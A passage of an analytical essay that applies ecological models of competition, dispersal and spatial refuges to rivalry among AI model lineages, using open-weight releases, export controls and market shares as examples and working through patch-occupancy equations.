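# Spatial structure and dispersal limits in competition among AI lineages

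## What it means for AI lineages to compete across space

Ecologists study how competing species divide up a landscape, especially how a species that loses most direct contests can still survive somewhere in it. The same question applies to AI lineages. Each lineage is a line of models descended from one developer's or one base model's weights, and counts as one competitor. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. The landscape is the data centres, company networks and national markets where models run or find users.

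Lineages differ widely in how they move through space. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its largest model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) had announced the date in advance. The page collected more than 4,000 likes in half an hour, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, and hosting companies outside China such as Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced support for the model straight away. Likes don't measure downloads, but hosting a model requires a copy of it, so Kimi K3 was probably on foreign servers within hours. The American company Anthropic keeps the weights of its model Claude Fable 5 private, and the US government barred overseas users from it in June, from the 12th to the 30th according to the forum post *The Next Ecology*.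 Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* mentions the episode among US export controls. No single order could do the same to Kimi K3, because organisations that Moonshot does not control now hold copies.

A lineage that is better than the rest at whatever users pay for may still fail to displace them. Separate national hardware, legal borders, isolated networks and the cost of running large models could keep it out of some places, where weaker lineages would survive. Or copying may be so easy that distance hardly matters, in which case the best lineage would spread everywhere and the others would disappear. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one ordinary disk drive. Ecological theory allows for both outcomes, depending on how freely competitors move and what happens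 to them when they arrive.

### Losing in one place and surviving in the region

Competitive exclusion occurs when one competitor disappears because another does better on the same limiting resource. Much of the classical theory describes it within a single closed community. Leibold, Holyoak and colleagues (2004), in *The metacommunity concept*, reviewed what changes when species move between many communities, which they collectively call a metacommunity. Each community occupies a patch, a discrete area of habitat. Dispersal is the movement of individuals between sites, and a species colonises a patch only when it establishes a population where it had none before.

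Two species of water flea, A and B, might share a field of small ponds and eat the same algae. Where they meet, A leaves too little algae for B to replace its dead, and B dies out in that pond. But B spreads faster. Every year a few ponds dry up and refill, and B usually reaches a refilled pond, breeds and sends out offspring before A arrives. If B is fast enough, both species persist in the field year after year, even though B would eventually lose in any pond watched for long enough. Ecologists say that the two coexist regionally but not locally. They call the underlying pattern, in which the better competitor is slower to reach new patches, a competition–colonization tradeoff.

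In that example all the ponds are alike. If some of them are too acidic for A, B can survive there without being quick, so those ponds are a spatial refuge for B. Real ponds seem to be closer to this case. In the studies that Leibold and colleagues review, species arriving from elsewhere in the region mostly failed to establish themselves in a pond's plankton unless a disturbance came first, and even unusually heavy immigration from other types of habitat changed the local community little.

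Dispersal can also sustain a species in a pond where it is losing to competitors, because immigrants replace those that die. Similarly, a developer could use earnings from one country to run a loss-making service in another. But this kind of coexistence needs patches that favour different competitors, and Leibold and colleagues report that very high dispersal makes local communities alike and can then reduce the number of species in the whole region. The view that easy copying will let one AI lineage take over resembles this high-dispersal case, with the added claim that the same lineage is best nearly everywhere.

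For AI, local coexistence would mean that several lineages stay in use in the same national market or the same company. Regional coexistence is a weaker condition, since one lineage could hold all of one country and a different lineage all of another. Worldwide totals of users or downloads don't show which kind of coexistence is occurring. The distinction also depends on how one defines the patches. If every bank in a country uses one model and every hospital uses a rival, the two lineages coexist locally when the patch is the country, but only regionally when the patch is the organisation. Leibold and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in nature, where communities often lack clear edges.

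### Ecological terms and their AI counterparts

Others have already applied ecological and evolutionary models to AI. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators of AI risk from population and ecosystem models. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) gave an AI interpretation of each term in an evolutionary model. They did not include patches or dispersal, so those rows in the table below adapt definitions from Leibold and colleagues.

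| Term | In ecology | For AI lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One organism | One running instance of a model or, as Lo and Zhao count, a fixed amount of compute |
| Patch | A discrete area of habitat | A data centre, an organisation's network or a national market |
| Birth | An organism produces offspring | An operator starts another instance, or a developer carries the lineage into its next release |
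| Death | An organism dies | An operator shuts an instance down, a developer retires a model, or a customer replaces it with a rival |
| Generation | One lifespan | One cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at months to a year |
| Dispersal | Individuals move from one site to another | Someone copies weights into a patch, or a provider serves users there from outside |
| Establishment | Arrivals found a population where the species was absent | A model comes into actual use, for which it needs hardware, permission and demand |
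| Resource | Food, light or space | Compute, energy and paying users |

The size of an AI lineage depends on what counts as an individual. Lo and Zhao define an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances and population size measures compute. If one counts running copies instead, a lineage of small models on a million phones outnumbers a giant model in a few data centres, even if the giant model uses far more hardware and earns far more money. Neither count is wrong, but a lineage can grow by one measure while it shrinks by the other, so anyone who claims that a lineage is shrinking needs to say which measure they are using.

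Download counts don't show how many organisations run a lineage's models. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Qwen models (models whose weights anyone may download and run), claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivative models, according to a company statement reported by Business Standard. All those derivatives count as one lineage because they descend from Qwen's weights. But a download shows only that a copy arrived somewhere. The same organisation may download a file many times, and many files are never run.

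Compute is the resource whose scarcity is easiest to document. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot rents much of the hardware it trains on. It also reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad. In ecological terms, a shortage would slow the lineage's births. Exclusion requires both scarcity and competitors that draw on the same supply, so two lineages that run on different chips and sell to different customers may hardly compete.

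### Copied weights and remote service

AI lineages can disperse in two ways, which face different obstacles. Someone can copy a model's weights into a patch, where local hardware then runs the model. In remote service, the model stays where it is, and only questions and answers cross the border. Most users of the leading American models use only remote service. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that they can talk to GPT or Claude through an app but never possess the model.

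Kimi K3 spread both as a remote service and as downloadable weights within two weeks. Moonshot launched the service on 17 July and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A lineage that spreads by remote service can grow only as fast as its provider can buy or rent chips. Moonshot released the weights ten days after the launch, which shifted much of the work of supplying chips to others. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told Scientific American that an open release lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have already paid for.

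The main obstacle to spreading a model by copying its weights is having the hardware to run them where they arrive. Kimi K3 is free to download, but it is far too large for an ordinary PC and needs a server with several graphics processors, the chips on which large models run, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that hardware costs will keep most users from hosting it themselves. Many of them will therefore use the model through a cloud company that has the hardware. This combines both kinds of dispersal, because the weights are copied once to the host, which then serves its customers from a distance.

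A barrier to one kind of dispersal does not necessarily stop the other. A government can block requests to a foreign service at its border, but this does not affect a copy already running on a domestic server. An air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or other outside networks, shuts out every remote service, yet its operators can carry weights in on a drive. Conversely, residents of a country without advanced chips can use the largest models through a service abroad, even though those models cannot be run domestically.

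Chinese developers exploited a similar gap to get compute. US export controls restricted the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China, so some developers rented such chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. A further US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for large amounts of this remote computing. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing it need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, under guidance the US Commerce Department issued on 1 December.

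A model's abilities can also cross a border without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. According to The Business Times, Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that the performance of its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. A distilled model has none of its teacher's weights, so it does not belong to the teacher's lineage, but it may acquire some of the abilities that made the teacher competitive. A developer that serves a patch from outside may therefore win customers there but also help train its local rivals' models. A ban on the service would take away those customers and make distillation harder.

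### Where the comparison strains

AI models, unlike water fleas in a pond, currently need human permission to occupy a patch. Lo and Zhao point out that humans now decide which systems to deploy, fund and replicate, and they list selection by human organisations among the things their model leaves out. A ministry may keep a worse model because it is domestic, and a company may keep one because the contract has a year to run. The lineage then survives in that patch, but a single decision can remove it without any change in the model or the hardware.

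Human choice also makes it less clear what "weaker" means. In the pond, the stronger competitor is the one that remains when both are present. For AI, people tend to use test scores instead, which leave out price. Scientific American reports that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests, while Leung puts K3's price at roughly half that of some American competitors. K3 may be the stronger competitor for a customer with simple tasks and a small budget.

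The case for a competition–colonization tradeoff is weaker for AI than for organisms. Leibold and colleagues warn that models built on the tradeoff fail if the species never evolved it, and no law of nature imposes it on AI developers. Limited compute is still some reason to expect it. Chan argues that a shortage of compute makes open release more attractive to Chinese laboratories, so developers with fewer chips have a motive to let their models spread freely. But OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models while reserving their most capable systems for controlled services, so each has both fast colonisers and strong competitors, though either company could end this policy at any time.

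Developers also improve their models deliberately and quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. If a better lineage takes several years to push a worse one out of a market, and the worse one gets a new chance to catch up every six months, the ranking may change before exclusion is complete. The pond example assumes that A stays better than B throughout the contest.

The last difficulty is deciding how many separate populations a lineage has. Models of many patches usually assume that local populations die out largely independently, so that a species lost from one pond can return from others. A developer that serves the whole world from its own machines can update or withdraw every copy at once. Lo and Zhao's model captures part of this, because a failure of shared weights or infrastructure hits all instances of a lineage together. An open-weight developer cannot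 update or withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so an old version lasts as long as somebody keeps running it. A closed lineage with users in a hundred countries may therefore behave more like one population than a hundred, and the pond example fits open-weight lineages better.

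## How a weaker competitor can survive by spreading faster

The weaker water flea in the pond example survives because it reaches refilled ponds first, but a small head start would not be enough. In the standard model of a competition–colonization tradeoff, the minimum speed at which the weaker competitor must spread grows with the square of the stronger one's speed. Easier copying could therefore harm weaker AI lineages even if it speeds up every lineage's spread equally.

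The model counts patches instead of individuals. Richard Levins devised it for a single species, and he and David Culver added a second in 1971. Alan Hastings studied the effect of disturbance on it in 1980, and David Tilman extended it to any number of species in 1994. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (Aguirre, Capitán and Alonso, 2026) reviews these models and their main alternatives. The models are about barnacles, grasses and trees, so each assumption needs checking before anyone applies the results to AI.

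### One lineage alone

Suppose that a region contains many identical patches, say the networks of many companies, and that each network either runs the lineage or stands empty. Let p be the share of patches that the lineage occupies. Each occupied patch gives rise to c attempts per unit of time to establish the lineage in some other patch, picked at random, and an attempt succeeds if that patch is empty. Occupied patches fall empty at rate e. The share then changes according to

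dp/dt = c·p·(1 − p) − e·p

and settles where gains equal losses, at p = 1 − e/c. If c is no greater than e, the lineage disappears even without a competitor.

Measuring time in average stays sets e = 1. If companies keep a model for two years on average, one unit of time is two years, and c = 2 means each company using the lineage leads to two attempts to spread elsewhere in that time. The lineage then fills half of the patches, compared with nine-tenths when c = 10.

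For AI, the colonization rate c has to include establishment as well as dispersal. If a hospital takes a year to approve a new supplier, c depends far more on that approval than on download speed.

The model assumes that every patch is equally easy to reach from every other. This describes seeds poorly, since most land near the parent plant, but it is reasonable for AI weights. Two other assumptions fit AI less well. The model allows at most one lineage per patch, but a company can run several AI models at once, so a patch may have to represent something smaller, such as one task within the company. The model also makes a lineage's growth depend on how many patches it already holds, as if only existing users could recruit new ones, but a developer can approach every company directly.

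### Adding a stronger lineage

Now let two lineages share the region. The stronger one takes over any patch it reaches, whether the patch is empty or already runs the weaker lineage, so the weaker one has no effect on it at all. With the subscript 1 for the stronger lineage and 2 for the weaker, the equations are

dp₁/dt = c₁·p₁·(1 − p₁) − e·p₁

dp₂/dt = c₂·p₂·(1 − p₁ − p₂) − e·p₂ − c₁·p₁·p₂

where the last term counts the weaker lineage's losses to takeovers.

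The weaker lineage survives if it can grow from a handful of patches once the stronger one has settled at 1 − e/c₁. At that point a share e/c₁ of the patches is free of the stronger lineage, so each patch that the weaker one holds gains it c₂·e/c₁ new patches per unit of time. It loses patches at rate e because they fall empty, and at rate c₁·p₁, which equals c₁ − e, because the stronger lineage takes them. The losses add up to c₁. The weaker lineage therefore grows if c₂·e/c₁ is greater than c₁, or

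c₂ > c₁²/e

Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024) derive the same condition from the same equations in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*. The square appears because a faster competitor both leaves fewer patches free and takes over the weaker lineage's patches sooner.

With e = 1 and c₁ = 2, the weaker lineage needs a rate c₂ above 4 to survive. If c₂ = 6, the stronger lineage settles at 1/2 of the patches and the weaker at 1/6, with 1/3 empty. Since the stronger lineage does not hold a share 1 − p₁ = e/c₁ of the patches, the condition is equivalent to c₂ > e/(1 − p₁)², so the weaker lineage must spread faster when the stronger one holds more patches.

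| Stronger lineage's rate (e = 1) | Share of patches it holds | Rate the weaker lineage must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 5 | 80% | 25 |
| 10 | 90% | 100 |
| 100 | 99% | 10,000 |

### What cheaper copying does

Suppose that some improvement, such as faster networks or simpler installation, doubles the speed at which both lineages spread. The stronger one goes from 2 to 4 and the weaker from 6 to 12. The weaker lineage now needs a speed above 16, so it disappears, although it still spreads three times as fast as its rival. An improvement of 50 per cent for both would be enough to remove it. When an improvement multiplies both lineages' speeds by the same factor, the speed the weaker one needs to survive is multiplied by the square of that factor.

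The weaker lineage could still escape if it could always become faster. Some maximum rate must exist, however, because companies take time to choose, test and install anything. Call that maximum γ. Since the weaker lineage needs more than c₁²/e and cannot have more than γ, a stronger lineage excludes every weaker one once

c₁ ≥ √(γ·e)

With e = 1 and γ = 100, the stronger lineage needs a rate of only 10, a tenth of the fastest possible rate, to exclude every weaker lineage.

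This formula expresses the argument that copying is too easy for weaker lineages to survive, and the argument is strong if the model's assumptions hold. Much depends on γ and e, which nobody seems to have measured for AI. If the adopting organisations limit how fast lineages spread, near-instant copying does little to raise γ. It may instead push all lineages towards the same rate, which is also bad for the weaker lineage, because the condition requires it to spread more than c₁/e times as fast as its rival.

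The rate e matters as much as the speeds. In their supplement, Miller and colleagues note that less disturbance lets the best competitors dominate at the expense of the rest. When patches seldom fall empty, the weaker lineage finds few openings, while the stronger one can still take over occupied patches. For AI, e counts only departures not caused by a rival, such as when a project is cancelled or a server is retired. A company that replaces one model with another overnight never becomes an empty patch. If most departures are replacements of this kind, e is small and the weaker lineage needs a very high speed to survive.

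### Growing and shrinking numbers of patches

The pond example has a fixed number of ponds, but companies keep building data centres. If the number of patches grows at rate g and the new ones open empty, each lineage's share shrinks at rate g through dilution, on top of its ordinary losses. In both equations e becomes e + g, and the weaker lineage survives if

c₂ > c₁²/(e + g)

In the pair with the doubled rates, 4 and 12, the weaker lineage disappears when the number of patches is constant, because it would need a rate above 16. If the number of patches grows with g = 0.5, it only needs a rate above 10.7, so it survives, and the stronger lineage's share falls from 75 to 62.5 per cent. If a unit of time is two years, g = 0.5 means growth of about 28 per cent a year. Growth at that pace would offset much of the harm that cheaper copying does to the weaker lineage.

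It has this effect only if the new patches are open to all. A data centre that a developer builds for its own models is occupied from the first day. In the same example, a weaker lineage with a rate of 10 would lose share every year but still gain patches, because the total would grow faster than its share shrank. The lineage's own sales might then not show that it was being excluded in terms of market share.

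Ecologists have also studied the opposite case, in which a share D of the patches vanishes for good and every attempt to colonise a vanished patch is wasted. The stronger lineage then settles at 1 − D − e/c₁ of the original patches. With the original rates of 2 and 6, losing half of the patches eliminates the stronger lineage. The weaker one grows from 1/6 to 1/3 of the original number because it no longer suffers takeovers. Better competitors are more vulnerable here because they are slower to replace the patches they lose.

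Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, found the same bias when they raised the death rate in simulated communities of 20 species. The poor colonisers, which were also the better competitors, lost most. When the death rate rose from 0.05 to 0.35, the best competitor's natural colonisation rate was too low to make up for its deaths.

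The result about vanished patches probably applies only partly to AI. Seeds still land on a paved field and die, but a developer stops offering its model to a data centre that has closed. If closures strike at random and every later attempt goes to a surviving patch, the equations for the shares of the remaining patches don't change, and neither lineage gains. A rise in e is easier to imagine. If wars, bankruptcies or power cuts often forced organisations to start again, lineages that could re-establish themselves quickly would benefit even if they were worse at the job.

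### Many lineages at once

With more than two competitors, each survivor excludes the lineages ranked just below it that spread too slowly. Ecologists call the range of excluded rates the survivor's niche shadow. For the lineage with a rate of 2, the shadow runs from 2 to 4. The upper end of a shadow is the square of the lineage's rate divided by the threshold it had to beat, so a second lineage with a rate of 6, which had to beat 4, casts a shadow from 6 to 36/4, or 9. If the second lineage's rate were 4.5, its shadow would end at about 5.1, because a lineage that only just survives is under heavy pressure and leaves more room for the next.

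Miller and colleagues drew colonisation rates at random, ranked the slowest species as the best competitor and the fastest as the worst, and worked out which species survived. They used four main distributions of rates and pools of two to more than a thousand species, with 100,000 random draws for each combination. On average about half of the pool survived, and in large pools the share was nearly always close to half. An upper limit on colonisation rates made little difference. As pools grew, the shadows shrank in proportion, so they did not fill the range of possible speeds, and each survivor still excluded about one other species.

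This is consistent with the argument from the maximum rate γ because Miller and colleagues rank the slowest species to spread as the best competitor. In one of their distributions, rates are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and patches fall empty at rate 1. In a pool of 64 species, the slowest has a rate of about 1.015 on average, so the best competitor can barely persist on its own and casts almost no shadow. If the best competitor had a rate of 1.5, its shadow would reach 2.25, beyond the top of the range, and it would exclude every other species. The 50 per cent figure is therefore hard to use for AI, because it depends on the best lineage being the slowest to spread, whereas those who expect one lineage to take over think the best lineage will also be fast.

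The order of arrival also matters. Miller and colleagues found that when species from a fixed pool could keep trying to invade, the community ended up the same as if all had arrived together. When each new species had only one chance, diversity still grew without limit, but only logarithmically. After 300 arrivals, their guaranteed minimum is an average of about five coexisting species, though their simulations produced substantially more. Model releases look more like the second case, at least if developers don't re-release failed models unchanged. A steady stream of new lineages would then increase the number of survivors very slowly.

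A limit on how fast competitors can spread may also affect which of the survivors are common. Yamauchi, Ito and Shibasaki (2021), in *Colonization process determines species diversity via competitive quasi‐exclusion*, simulated communities in which each further loss of competitive ability brought a smaller gain in speed. Abundance rose and fell along the competitive ranking, because a common species suppressed the one just below it, which reduced the pressure on the next. If AI lineages behaved similarly, a lineage might have a tiny market share because it ranks just below a very successful competitor.

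### What market shares can and cannot prove

One might hope to look at market shares and tell whether weaker lineages are surviving by speed. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, proved that this is impossible. They ran the model backwards, starting from the shares and solving for the colonisation rates that would produce them. With e = 1 the answers for the first two competitors are

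c₁ = 1/(1 − p₁)

c₂ = 1/[(1 − p₁)·(1 − p₁ − p₂)]

and a similar formula covers any number of further competitors. Shares of 1/2 and 1/6 give back the rates 2 and 6. But one can just as well suppose that the lineage with 1/6 of the patches is the stronger. The formulas then give it a rate of 1.2 and its larger rival a rate of 3.6, and the model again settles at exactly the same shares. The dominant competitor may be the most common or the rarest, and the shares alone can't tell which.

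The proof holds for the basic model. It means that if several lineages kept stable shares for two years, that would fit a competition–colonization tradeoff whatever the shares were. Learning more would require separately measuring how fast the lineages spread and how they rank as competitors. For AI, that might mean recording how long each lineage takes to come into use after release, and which lineage organisations keep after trying two side by side.

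The proportion of empty patches is more informative. If no competitor's rate can exceed γ, the occupied share cannot exceed 1 − 1/γ. Hastings and colleagues give a stricter limit, 1 − 1/√γ, which is nearly right when the fastest competitor is rare but does not always hold. If 6 is the highest possible rate, their limit is 59 per cent, yet lineages with rates 2 and 6 together fill two-thirds of the patches. Under the looser limit, if 99 per cent of patches already run some model, at least one lineage must have a rate of 100 or more, meaning it makes at least 100 attempts to spread from each patch it occupies during an average stay. Where that is implausible, something other than this tradeoff must be keeping the weaker lineages alive.

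### Whether newcomers can displace occupants

All of these results assume that the stronger competitor takes over an occupied patch as soon as it arrives. Yu and Wilson (2001), in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, objected that many organisms can't do this. A seed, for example, can't kill a grown tree and can only compete with other seeds for the spot once the tree dies. Yu and Wilson argued that the tradeoff alone does not produce coexistence in such cases, but found that competitors could still coexist if the density of patches varied from place to place.

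In the model, if nobody can displace an occupant, both lineages grow only into empty patches. With spreading rates of 2 and 6, the faster lineage keeps spreading until 1/6 of the patches are empty. For each patch it holds, the slower lineage then gains 1/3 of a patch per unit of time and loses one, so it disappears even if it is the stronger competitor. Aguirre and colleagues report that strict preemption, the rule that an occupant always keeps its place, generally leaves a single species. They think displacement is plausible for sea squirts and some grassland plants and negligible in tropical forests.

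Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues replied in 2006, in *Coexistence in a metacommunity*, with a model that falls between these extremes, where a newcomer sometimes displaces the occupant and sometimes fails. They found that partial protection of occupants can make coexistence more likely, provided that species are not strongly limited in how well they can colonise and that the better competitor does not win every contest. Adler (2006), in *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)*, illustrated this with randomly drawn pairs of species. The probability that a pair could coexist was 0.284 when the chance of a takeover was at most one in ten, against 0.115 when occupants had no such protection. He added that choosing species in a way that favoured slow colonisers would reverse the result. In their response, Calcagno and colleagues accepted that the outcome depends on which species are available.

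A simplified version shows what partial protection does. Let the stronger lineage succeed in a share a of its attempts on patches that the weaker one holds, and let the weaker lineage never displace the stronger. The weaker one can then grow from a few patches if

c₂ > c₁·[1 + a·(c₁ − e)/e]

With e = 1 and c₁ = 10, the weaker lineage needs a rate of 100 to survive if every takeover succeeds, but only 19 if one in ten does. Protection from takeover can also eliminate the stronger lineage. If the stronger lineage has a rate of 2, the weaker has a rate of 6, and one takeover in ten succeeds, the stronger dies out because it spreads too slowly to survive on empty patches alone and takes over too few occupied ones.

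For AI, *a* would depend on how hard it is to switch models. A company that reaches several models through the same cloud service may be able to change supplier in an afternoon, which is close to instant displacement. A company that has built its software around one model, trained its staff on it and signed a long contract is closer to Yu and Wilson's tree. The value of *a* probably varies widely between patches. Where it is low, the cheap-copying argument is much weaker, because it assumes the best lineage can displace the others wherever it arrives.

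Even so, the required rate never falls below c₁. A weaker lineage that spreads no faster than its rival still loses eventually, but protection can delay the loss for a long time. If both lineages have a rate of 10 and e = 1, the ratio of the weaker one's share to the stronger one's falls at rate 9a. With stays of two years, the ratio halves in about eight weeks if every takeover succeeds, in about a year and a half if one in ten does, and in about fifteen years if one in a hundred does. The ranking of the two lineages would probably change several times over fifteen years.

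Calcagno and colleagues also dropped the rule that the better competitor wins every contest, and this alone made coexistence less likely. In AI, too, the better lineage surely doesn't win everywhere, because customers differ in what they need and some choose badly. Pillai and Guichard (2012), in *Competition-Colonization Trade-Offs, Competitive Uncertainty, and the Evolutionary Assembly of Species*, found that such uncertainty matters more once species can evolve. Under strict ranking, a mutant that competes slightly better wins every contest while losing only a little speed. Selection therefore pushed each species towards slower spread until it was so rare that chance wiped it out. When outcomes were moderately uncertain, this slowing stopped and several species persisted. When outcomes were very uncertain and speed had an upper limit, a community of two species collapsed to one, because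 the weaker species would have had to spread faster than the limit to survive.

Developers move along this tradeoff from one release to the next, for example by building larger models that perform better but run on fewer machines. But they can reverse course when they see their sales falling, which natural selection cannot do. The runaway decline in Pillai and Guichard's simulations may therefore not apply to AI. The collapse from two species to one is more relevant, since it requires only contests with uncertain outcomes and a maximum speed.

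### Competitors that escape the tradeoff

In the basic model, a competitor can be strong or spread quickly, but not both. Plants face this tradeoff because the resources they use to make each seed larger can't also be used to make more seeds. The nearest equivalent for AI is model size, since a small model runs on more kinds of hardware but usually performs worse. But this tradeoff hardly constrains a developer that gives away some models and keeps its best ones private, as OpenAI and Google do.

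Catford and colleagues studied what happens when one species breaks the rule. Their examples are plants that people have carried to new countries. The Monterey pine is native to a tiny area of California and Mexico, where fires, a parasite and disease kill many trees. Foresters have planted it on more than four million hectares around the world, and it invades native vegetation in much of the Southern Hemisphere. Planting gives it a supply of seeds that doesn't depend on how common it is in the wild, and more of its trees survive because it has left its enemies behind.

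They added both advantages to the patch model, representing the seed supply with a term h, the rate at which seeds from outside reach patches. They then gave such a supply to the tenth-ranked of 20 species that could coexist. In their illustrative community, three other species died out with h = 0.025, five with 0.05, and seven with 0.1. All the losers ranked below the favoured species, and those closest to it in speed suffered most. Only 250 of 500 million random combinations had produced a community of 20 coexisting species.

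For an AI lineage, h could stand for everything the developer does from the centre, whether it offers a remote service or places weights with hosts in new countries. In the example with rates of 2 and 6, suppose that the stronger lineage gets an outside supply of h = 0.5. Its share rises only from 50 to 64 per cent, but the weaker lineage now needs a rate above 7.7 instead of 4, so with its rate of 6 it disappears. Longer stays have a similar effect. If the stronger lineage's patches fell empty half as often in the original example, and nothing else changed, the weaker one would need a rate above 10.

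Catford and colleagues caution that most introduced species don't become dominant and that many never establish themselves outside cultivation. The extinctions their model predicts would usually come tens to hundreds of generations after the invasion begins. In AI generations, that would be at least several years and perhaps many decades. The comparison is loose, though, because customers can switch models faster than one generation of plants replaces another.

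If the weaker lineage also has an outside supply, it no longer dies out in the model. Suppose both lineages have a rate of 10 and only the weaker one has a supply, with h = 0.5. The weaker lineage would die out without the supply, but now it keeps about one patch in two hundred because its developer keeps placing it in empty patches before the stronger lineage reaches them. It survives as long as someone pays for those placements.

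## When a barrier protects and when it only delays

In the models so far, the same lineage is best in every patch, so a weaker lineage survives only by spreading faster or because someone keeps paying to place it. Real markets and networks probably vary more from place to place. A lineage that loses in most places may still be the best choice in one country because of its language skills, its price or the chips installed there.

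A local lineage may persist behind a border because it has an advantage there or because the border keeps a better rival out. These cases look much alike from outside. In each, people behind the border use a lineage that loses elsewhere. The cases differ in what would happen if a few organisations inside the border already ran the outside lineage. If its use would spread to their neighbours, the border is a barrier between similar patches, and the local lineage is safe only while the border holds. If its use would dwindle, the patches differ, and the local lineage has a home advantage that doesn't depend on keeping every rival out.

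Laws can create barriers between patches or differences between them. A ban on foreign models is a barrier. A rule that makes public bodies prefer domestic models changes which lineage wins inside the country, so it counts as a difference between patches even if the domestic models are technically worse.

### How long a barrier delays exclusion

Suppose that a stronger lineage has got into a patch where it has a growth advantage s, meaning that its use grows faster than the local lineage's by s per year. The ratio of its share to the local lineage's share is then multiplied by e^s every year, or by about 7.4 if s = 2. To go from 1 to 99 per cent of the patch, the newcomer must raise this ratio from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the takeover lasts

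9.2/s years

or 4.6 years if s = 2. For the first 1.2 of those years the newcomer has less than 10 per cent of the patch, so a barrier that has already failed can look as if it were working.

This calculation starts when the newcomer already has 1 per cent. A leaky barrier also delays that start. Let q be the newcomer's share, and suppose that a fraction m of the local lineage's users switch to it each year because of what comes through the barrier. Then

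dq/dt = s·q·(1 − q) + m·(1 − q)

Starting from no newcomers at all, with s = 2, the takeover goes as follows.

| Fraction switching because of the leak each year | Years until the newcomer has half the patch | Years until it has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.01% | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Stopping nine-tenths of the leak adds only about 1.2 years of delay, because the newcomer's growth inside the patch soon matters more than further arrivals. To gain ten years, a government would have to cut the leak by a factor of nearly 500 million, which in practice means keeping the newcomer out entirely.

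A complete barrier protects the local lineage from a stronger one until the barrier fails. If each barrier fails at an unpredictable time, after ten years on average, a lineage with one patch is protected for ten years on average. With ten patches whose barriers fail independently, the last barrier falls after about 29 years on average, and with a hundred patches, after about 52. But if all the barriers depend on one trade agreement or one company's policy, they fall together after ten years on average, however many patches there are.

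Moving faster does not save a weaker competitor once the stronger one is in every patch. *Spatial Heterogeneity, Source-Sink Dynamics, and the Local Coexistence of Competing Species* (Amarasekare and Nisbet, 2001) models two patches in which populations grow, compete and exchange members. The patch models in the previous section track only which competitor holds each patch, whereas this one also tracks population sizes. When one species was the better competitor in both patches and each species could reach either patch, the weaker one disappeared even if it moved between them much faster. It was shrinking in each patch, so moving individuals from one to the other could not make it grow.

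The result changed when the stronger species could not colonise one of the patches. The weaker species then had a refuge there, and emigrants from it could also maintain a population in the shared patch. Amarasekare and Nisbet had in mind a real pair of parasitoids that attack the same butterfly. Field researchers had found the better disperser in every butterfly population they sampled, while the better competitor was missing from some.

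### When local conditions favour the local lineage

Now suppose that the local lineage is the better one in its own patch, with a growth advantage s over outsiders. Let p be its share, and suppose that outsiders replace a fraction m of its users each year regardless of which lineage suits the patch better. The local share changes according to

dp/dt = s·p·(1 − p) − m·p

and stops changing when s·(1 − p) = m, which gives

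p = 1 − m/s

This has the same form as a single lineage's share in the patch model, 1 − e/c, with replacement by outsiders corresponding to patches falling empty.

If s = 0.2 and m = 0.05 per year, the local lineage keeps 75 per cent of the patch indefinitely. If m = 0.3, the formula gives a negative share, so the local lineage disappears even though it is still the better choice there. Starting from the whole patch, it falls to half in about three years, but the decline then slows, and it takes about 35 years in total to fall to 1 per cent.

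Reducing the leak matters much more here than between similar patches. Halving m from 0.3 to 0.15 lets the lineage keep a lasting share of 25 per cent instead of eventually disappearing.

For AI, m covers changes of model that have little to do with how well the model serves the patch. A multinational company might put all its foreign subsidiaries on one model, or a software company might bundle an assistant with office programs that its customers already use. When a customer picks the model that works better locally, that choice belongs in s. Counting it in m as well would overstate the threat to the local lineage.

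The formula also assumes that s stays the same for years. An advantage of 0.2 is small, and the outside lineage's next release could reverse it. The local lineage would then be the weaker one, behind a leaky barrier. Advantages from law or incompatible hardware probably last longer than a lead in test scores, because a new release doesn't remove them.

### Populations that depend on supply from elsewhere

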